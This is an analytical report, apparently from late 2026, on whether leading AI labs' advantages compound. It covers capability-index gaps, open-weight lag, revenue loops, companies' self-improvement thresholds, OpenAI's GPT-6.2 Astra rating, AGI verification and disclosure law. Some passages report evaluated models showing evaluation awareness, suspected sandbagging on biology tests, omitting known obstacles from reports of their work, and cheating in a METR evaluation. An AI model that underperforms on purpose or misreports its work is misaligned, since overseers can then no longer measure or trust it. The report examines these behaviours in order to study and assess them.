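| 1 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | Claude Opus 4.8, 158.3 | 2.6 months |

OpenAI's lead was almost the same at the end as at the start, and eight days later Claude Fable 5 nearly eliminated it with a score of 161.0. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the scores could hide a slow trend. A lead that doubled every three months would have reached 20 months by June, which would be clear despite that uncertainty.

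American companies as a group have kept their lead for longer. Every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. The average doesn't show whether the gap is growing.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are another group of followers. According to Epoch AI, the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months between January and May 2026. The lead appears to have widened slightly. In points, the gap was about 7 in the first period and 8 in the second, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 for the second figure.

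The length of the gap also depends on when a follower counts as having caught up. Epoch AI refits the index many times on resampled data and counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. This rule gives a gap of four months. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the gap is six months, and dividing the 8 points by 14 points a year gives nearly seven. All three figures describe the same models, so gaps measured at different dates are comparable only if they use the same rule.

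The gap between open-weight and closed models seems to have narrowed on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

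Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a cyber gap of 6 to 7 months in October 2026, using its own index. This isn't evidence of a rise from AISI's figure, because the two sources use different tests and different rules for what counts as catching up.

These gaps also measure past leads. An open model that matches February's closed models shows how long February's lead lasted, but April's lead may last longer. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large jumps in cyber capability in April, and AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the new Chinese model was significantly below the most recent leaders.

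### Leads that outsiders can't see

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figures may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more to public ones. The leading closed laboratories also don't always release their best models, and Epoch AI can only score models with enough public results. Its data list an early version of Mythos Preview without a score.

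The gap between two developers' public models can stay constant while the leader's true lead grows. Suppose a follower releases its models as soon as they are ready and trails the leader's public models by four months. If the leader waits one month before each release, its true lead is five months. If a few years later the public gap is still four months but the leader waits six months before each release, its true lead has doubled to ten months.

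METR's study of Anthropic included unreleased models, and they were improving about twice as fast as earlier ones. But no outsider has made the same measurement at OpenAI or Google, so the result can't show whether Anthropic was pulling ahead of the other two or all three companies were speeding up together.

Keeping a model private may also make it harder to copy. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, of distilling Anthropic's models. If followers catch up this way, every public release helps them close the gap, and a leader could widen it without doing better research by no longer releasing its best models.

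### The money loop

Being first may also bring in more money. Better models earn revenue, which pays for chips, which help make better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that individual companies already benefit from this loop, and think it could speed up AI progress even without a large effect on the wider economy. They expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the research loop.

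Their condition for acceleration changes when computing power can grow with revenue. In a simplified form, it is

*AI research loop / (1 − self-feedback) + capability's effect on revenue × computing's effect on capability > 1*

This assumes that chip purchases rise in proportion to revenue. It leaves out the extra data and experiments that money can buy, which would raise the total.

The earlier laboratory with a total elasticity of 0.9 had an AI research loop of 0.5 and a self-feedback of 0.4. Its first term is 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83, so its progress slows if its chips are fixed. Suppose 1% more capability brings in 0.5% more revenue, and 1% more computing power adds 0.4% to capability. The money loop then contributes 0.2, which raises the sum to 1.03, and progress accelerates. Revenue that pays for more chips can therefore push a company over the threshold even when research alone would not.

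Revenue growth can't show that an AI company's gains are funding further gains while investors pay for much of its computing. If a company's revenue rises from $10 billion to $20 billion while its spending on computing rises from $20 billion to $40 billion, investors must supply at least half of the computing budget in both years. Their money may also cause some of the revenue growth by letting the company sell its services below cost. Revenue, computing power and capability would all rise together even if revenue did little to fund the purchase of more chips. Google DeepMind's Jasjeet Sekhon has conceded that present revenue could not justify the industry's spending.

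Investors are probably part of the loop, as the companies could argue, because fast-growing revenue persuades them to invest. But they make the loop less reliable, because they can lose confidence while the models are still improving, or fund a rival that has hardly any revenue, which would narrow the leader's advantage. Better evidence would be a company that paid for a growing share of its chips with customer revenue left over after other costs, and then gained ground on rivals with less revenue.

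### Gains that spread between laboratories

Staff change jobs, researchers publish papers, and companies copy each other's products. This tends to narrow a lead, but it can also speed up the whole industry. In Burtsev's model, the industry can amplify its own gains even if no laboratory does so alone, and whether it does depends partly on the number of laboratories. If each gain leads to 0.7 of a further gain in the same laboratory and 0.15 in every other one, it leads to a total of 1 further gain with three laboratories and 1.15 with four.

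If followers copy the leader but produce nothing that the leader or other followers can use, the industry's reproduction number stays at 0.7. One-way distillation would therefore close the gap with the leader without making the industry self-amplifying.

Burtsev simulated three arrangements. The parameters are illustrative, and research effort is relative to a common baseline.

| Arrangement | Research effort | Years until the first AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
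|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Competing global blocs | 1.2 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

In the closed arrangement, the leading laboratory starts exactly at the threshold and the gap between the laboratories gradually widens. With open exchange, every laboratory starts below the threshold, yet the industry reaches both milestones sooner with a fifth less effort. The delay before a gain feeds back into research also differs between the arrangements, so the exchange of ideas isn't the only cause of the different results.

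If the model is roughly right, the small gaps between companies are poor evidence against compounding in the industry, because the same sharing could cause both the small gaps and the compounding. The gaps are evidence only against the idea that one company will keep the benefits.

### From more code to more output

A lead in AI is worth more if the customers who use the AI produce more. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

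At the top of that range, programmers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took more than twice as much activity. Some of the extra coding may have gone into trivial changes or been waiting for human review. Releases may also have become larger, in which case counting them understates the gain. The downloads are harder to explain away, although users have limited time for new software, however good it is.

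In July 2026, He and colleagues reported about twice as much merged work at one firm, which may not be typical. Merged work is closer to a finished product than raw activity because somebody has accepted it, but it still comes before release. If releases responded to merged work as weakly as they did to activity in the other study, a doubling would produce only about 19% more releases. The true figure is probably higher because merged work has already passed one of the steps before release.

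These findings also matter for the money loop because AI companies charge for use, so their revenue can track the 180% figure even if their customers' output tracks the 30% figure. That can continue as long as customers expect the benefits to arrive later. If they don't arrive, customers have a reason to cut back, which would leave less money for the next generation of chips.

Neither result measures compounding, which would require the gain itself to grow. If one generation of models raised releases by 30%, the next by 45% and the one after by 70%, at similar firms with similar spending on AI, the economic case would be much stronger. Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities is a reason to check for such growth, since algorithms could improve at an accelerating rate without output in the rest of the economy accelerating.

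### Results that would support a widening lead

The most direct evidence that a leader's advantage builds on itself would be that its rivals were more months behind at each of four or five successive dates, with catching up defined the same way each time. The tests would have to be private and include unreleased models from both the leader and its rivals. The same company would also need to stay ahead throughout, because a series of different leaders, each with a larger margin, would suggest bigger jumps rather than an advantage that builds on itself.

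Researchers would then have to find out why the gap was growing. If the leader had simply raised more money, its lead could last only as long as investors kept funding it. The claim would be stronger if the leader pulled further ahead of rivals with similar staff and chips because it used a better model in its research.

The cyber results allow a simpler check. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, so if the gap of 4 to 7 months that AISI reported holds, an open-weight model should match them between August and November. If none has done so by April 2027, the gap will have reached a year, longer than any AISI has reported. A single long gap could be a one-off like GPT-4's, so a second, even longer gap would be needed to suggest a trend.

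## Thresholds, disclosure and independent checking

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written down how much AI assistance in research would require them to take extra precautions. They wrote these thresholds to manage danger rather than to settle arguments about acceleration, but the thresholds are the closest thing the industry has to a written test for it. In November 2026, OpenAI declared that one of them had been met.

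### The thresholds and their baselines

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman AI research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is an improvement equivalent to the step from o1 to o3, two early reasoning models, which would have to take about four weeks.

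In 2025, Anthropic's policy set its threshold at "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". This meant that effective compute would have to grow as much in one year as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic put the average at about 35-fold a year, so two years of growth would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. The company has since reworded its policy, but its August 2026 risk report still used a factor of two for comparison.

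Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a level for AI that has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating". The February 2025 version gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example, but the September 2025 revision mentions only historical rates. A separate level covers AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

| Threshold | What has to happen | Baseline | Duration |
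|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | AI help worth one good engineer per researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | None stated |
| OpenAI, Critical (by speed) | A model generation in a fifth of the time | Progress in 2024 | Several months |
| Anthropic, 2025 text | Two years' growth in effective compute in one | Early 2018 to early 2024 | One year, observed or projected |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 text | Progress much faster, for example doubled | 2020 to 2024 | None stated |

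The choice of baseline can decide the result. On the ECI, the industry's pace had almost doubled against Google's 2020–2024 baseline before coding agents were in wide use. With that baseline, the only open question would be whether AI caused the increase. Anthropic's 2025 baseline is much harder to beat. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. A company that doubled this pace would reach 144-fold in a year, far below 1,000-fold.

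OpenAI's Critical level would be hard to miss if a company reached it through faster progress. At five times a pace of 15 ECI points a year, the company's models would gain 75 points a year, or nearly 19 in three months. The best public models took 13 months to gain 17 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

None of these thresholds tests for self-sustaining acceleration, because none requires the company to hold its staff and chips fixed. Giving each researcher an extra engineer could speed up a laboratory just once, and even full automation of research wouldn't be enough by itself to keep progress accelerating. A company could therefore truthfully claim to have crossed every threshold in the table while its feedback loop was too weak to sustain itself.

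The companies also decide for themselves whether their models have reached a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer, and Google relies on internal review bodies. Outsiders can disagree in public, as METR's Ajeya Cotra did over Anthropic's threshold, but they have no vote on the decision.

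### GPT-6.2 Astra's "High" rating

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. In the passages Zvi quotes, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, does not. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same split. According to OpenAI, none of the GPT-5.6 models had reached High in the summer. The company calls Astra the first model at the High threshold that it has deployed externally, which does not rule out an internal model having reached it earlier.

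In one of the tests, a model tries to shorten the training of a small language model. Astra cut the training time by an average of 42.87% (1.75 times as fast) and Sol by 14.59% (1.17 times as fast). The percentages come second-hand from a personal blog (therandomarchivist, in *2027*). They show a clear difference between the two models, but they don't show that Astra is as useful to every researcher as an engineer would be, because much of an engineer's job is nothing like this test.

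In a poll of OpenAI researchers, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to an engineer with a 2024 model, which comes closer to the wording of the threshold. If only 80% of all the company's researchers shared that preference, a random sample of 28 would include 27 or more of them about 1.5% of the time, so most of the company's researchers probably do share it if the 28 were typical.

Researchers' preferences are weaker evidence than a measurement, as METR's 2025 trial with programmers showed. Once nearly everyone prefers the model to one engineer, OpenAI's poll also can't distinguish a model worth 1.2 engineers from one worth ten, and that difference matters far more for compounding than the result OpenAI got. It would be more useful to ask researchers how many engineers they would accept in exchange for the model.

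Spending provides a rough cross-check. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, a plausible annual cost for a full-time engineer at such a company. At the 90th percentile OpenAI reports $23,000 a day, or nearly $6 million a year. A company would have little reason to spend that much on something worth less than an assistant. But OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models, and some of the use may be waste.

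GPT-6.2 Astra looks less remarkable on broader measures. Zvi notes that it and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 score about the same on the ECI, and that the gap between Astra and Sol on OpenAI's version of the index is very small, although only Astra crossed the threshold. Either a general index doesn't capture the skills that matter for AI research, or the threshold falls between two rather similar models.

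The card also contains reasons to doubt the tests. Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. Zvi suspects that Astra held back on some biology tests, and a model that did the same on research tasks would get too low a rating. Both new models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, so any measure that relies on an agent's account of what it finished would overstate its success.

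### The panel that was to verify AGI

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early backer, once tied large payments to the claim that OpenAI had built AGI. Under terms announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first, while its rights to models and products would run to 2032 regardless.

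The arrangement was a strong check in one respect: OpenAI stood to gain from a finding that AGI had arrived and Microsoft stood to lose, so each had a reason to find weaknesses in the other's evidence. However, the announcement did not specify a test or a margin, or name the panel members.

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A panel applying this definition would have to decide what counts as "most" work, whether to weight jobs by wages or by hours, and which humans to compare. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on a benchmark of automating multi-step workflows and 59.3% on one of realistic office tasks. Without results from people on the same tasks, these scores can't establish whether it outperforms humans, though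 a system that fails more than half of such workflows would be hard to call "autonomous".

Nobody has used the panel. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" at Astra's launch in September 2026, but the company made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Days earlier, Sam Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best an irrelevant marketing one, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. In April 2026 the two companies had already changed their agreement so that OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a cap, whatever its technology achieves. That removed the main financial reason for either side to ask experts for a verdict.

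### What US law requires of a claim

Altman's phrase points to a distinction in advertising law between factual claims and puffery, which is vague praise that nobody would take as fact. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects a company to have a reasonable basis for any factual claim before making it, and can act against a claim that is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their decision. Puffery doesn't need support. "Welcome to the AGI era" is probably puffery, but a benchmark score is a factual claim. So is OpenAI's claim, reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), that the new Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on professional work at a fraction of the cost. If such a comparison were false, Anthropic could sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets companies challenge a competitor's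 advertising.

The FTC has already dealt with a claim that a machine equalled human professionals. DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its output. DoNotPay settled for $193,000, and the final order, in early 2025, barred it from claiming without evidence that the service worked like a real lawyer. The lack of testing was enough for the FTC's case, so the agency didn't have to show how good the software was. That makes the case a useful precedent for advertising claims that a system is better than the best experts.

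Securities law protects investors in private share sales as well as public ones. Its main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements about important facts and statements that mislead because of what they omit. Investors who sue must normally show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading, or was reckless about whether it was.

Silence alone doesn't violate that rule, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2024, but a half-truth can. A company may say nothing about its failed proofs, but it would risk violating the rule if it told investors that its model usually solves open problems while knowing that the model had failed on thousands. An opinion can also mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that undermine its basis.

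In private lawsuits, a safe harbour protects listed companies' forward-looking statements if they come with meaningful warnings. Sundar Pichai's expectation of "continued acceleration because of RSI" would therefore be hard to challenge even if it turned out wrong. His implication that acceleration had already begun has less protection because it is about the present. The safe harbour doesn't cover initial public offerings, which mattered for Anthropic in November 2026, days before its stock-market debut. OpenAI had postponed its own listing until the following year and was raising private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

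These rules punish some false claims but do little to inform the public. A company can satisfy the FTC with an unpublished test, and investors with careful wording and a page of risk factors. Neither body of law would require Google to publish how much of Gemini 4's improvement came from chips.

### Figures that would settle more

Cunningham and colleagues listed data that they think companies could feasibly publish. The largest unknowns on the list are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories; how the laboratories divide research spending between people, data, computing power for experiments, and running AI agents; and how much AI contributes directly to research, for instance its share of technical advances.

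In standard economic models, if a laboratory spends its research budget sensibly, an input's share of the budget roughly equals the elasticity of research output with respect to that input. If AI agents account for 10% of spending, doubling the work they do raises output by about 7% (2^0.1 ≈ 1.07). If they account for 40%, it raises output by about 32%. A laboratory could publish these percentages each year without revealing its techniques, and a rising share for agents would be a sign that the feedback loop was getting stronger. The percentages would be less reliable if the laboratory were still guessing how much to spend on agents.

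If a developer discloses training computation, outsiders can estimate how much of a model's gain came from added computation, the most obvious alternative explanation to self-improvement. At the slope used earlier, each doubling of computation adds about 4.5 ECI points. Google called Gemini 4 its largest pre-training run so far but did not say how large it was. An eightfold increase in total training computation over its predecessor would account for about 13.5 points of any gain, while a twofold increase would account for only about 4.5.

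The share of advances that AI produces needs a careful definition, because it can be measured by number or by effect. If a new model contains 20 improvements to its training method, and AI proposed ten of them but those ten account for only 5% of the gain, then AI's share is half by number and 5% by effect. To report both figures, a laboratory would have to record who proposed each idea when it first came up, since people often misremember who deserves credit, and then measure how much each idea added.

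*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) proposes metrics that overlap with this list, including the share of research spending that goes to capital such as chips, and how researchers divide their time. If staff stop writing code and spend the saved hours reviewing it, time records would show that review is the new bottleneck. It also recommends that companies count incidents in which AI systems subvert the people overseeing them, and track whether safety research speeds up as much as other AI research. OpenAI has published part of that comparison, reporting that documented working time on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026 through new hires and internal transfers. This measures human effort and doesn't show whether the work kept up with the models.

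Randomised access to newer models would provide the best evidence of causation. Companies already use new models internally before release, so they could give a random half of their teams the newest one a month early and then swap the halves for the next model. Every team would have a good AI system throughout, which would avoid the problem METR had in 2026 with programmers who refused to work without one.

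Comparing each team with itself also reduces the number of teams the trial needs. In the earlier calculation, about 400 teams in total were needed to detect a 15% difference. If each team tried both models in a random order, and a team's output in one month had a correlation of 0.8 with its output in the next, about 40 teams would be enough. The comparison would be less reliable if teams shared results with each other, or if they kept habits they learned from the better model after losing access to it.

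### How much secrecy is justified

Companies have good reasons to withhold some of this evidence. If a rival learned that a laboratory's algorithmic efficiency had risen tenfold in a year, it would know that large gains were available and might look harder for them. Details of a training method are worth even more, and OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation with GPT-6.2. Safety is another reason, because published evidence of a strong feedback loop could persuade competitors and governments to race.

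But the argument for secrecy is much stronger for methods than for totals. From a figure for efficiency growth, competitors learn that something worked, but not what. Companies could also delay publication. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months, depending on how catching up is defined, so a year-old figure should be of little use to a competitor and would still let the public check last year's claims. Companies could also publish ranges, such as "training computation grew three- to fivefold".

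OpenAI argues that laboratories should be required to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. In its September report, it said that people can't debate AI's course without knowing how the most capable systems are developing. A rule that binds every company weakens the objection that disclosure puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, because its competitors must disclose too, though foreign rivals might not be covered. OpenAI also has an interest in which indicators become standard. It already publishes agent-hours and task success, which are easier for a company to accept than a randomised trial that might find little effect.

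### Who does the checking

Companies' self-reports are the easiest evidence to obtain and often the only evidence available. They are most credible when they go against the company's interest or include enough detail for others to find faults, as OpenAI's breakdown of success rates by type of work does. Their main weakness is selection, because a company can track 30 indicators and publish only the eight that changed.

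A commissioned review adds an outside judgement, and reviewers can often rule out a dramatic claim long before they can quantify a modest one. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, including the model's unedited reasoning. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that one way of treating Sol's cheating produced a time horizon of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, which is too wide to be a useful measurement. METR could still conclude that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level, because Sol was so far below it.

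The company still decides whether and when to invite a reviewer, and often what is published afterwards, as with the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic. Reviewers who hope to be invited back may soften their conclusions without intending to. A contract could reduce the problem by letting the reviewer publish its overall finding, whatever it is, and describe the kind of evidence each redaction hides.

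Embedded evaluators would work inside a company continuously. They could record a prediction before a new model's results came in, watch how researchers use agents day to day, and notice when someone changed the definition of an indicator. A visitor who arrives afterward has to reconstruct all of this from records and interviews. But evaluators who share an office with the researchers for a year may come to see things as the researchers do, so it would help if someone other than the company paid the evaluators and rotated them between laboratories.

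An auditor checks a published figure against the company's records under a written standard and signs an opinion, risking legal liability if it is careless. For example, to check Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, an auditor could draw 200 of the rated tasks at random and have people grade them without seeing Claude's ratings. The margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, small enough to show that the estimate was wrong if the true figure were 15%.

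Companies pay their financial auditors too, and after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s the United States created a regulator to inspect those auditors. AI has no such regulator and no equivalent of the accounting rules that define revenue. Until research acceleration has a comparable definition, an auditor could confirm that Anthropic calculated its 26% figure correctly, but only an experiment could show how much sooner the next model will arrive as a result.
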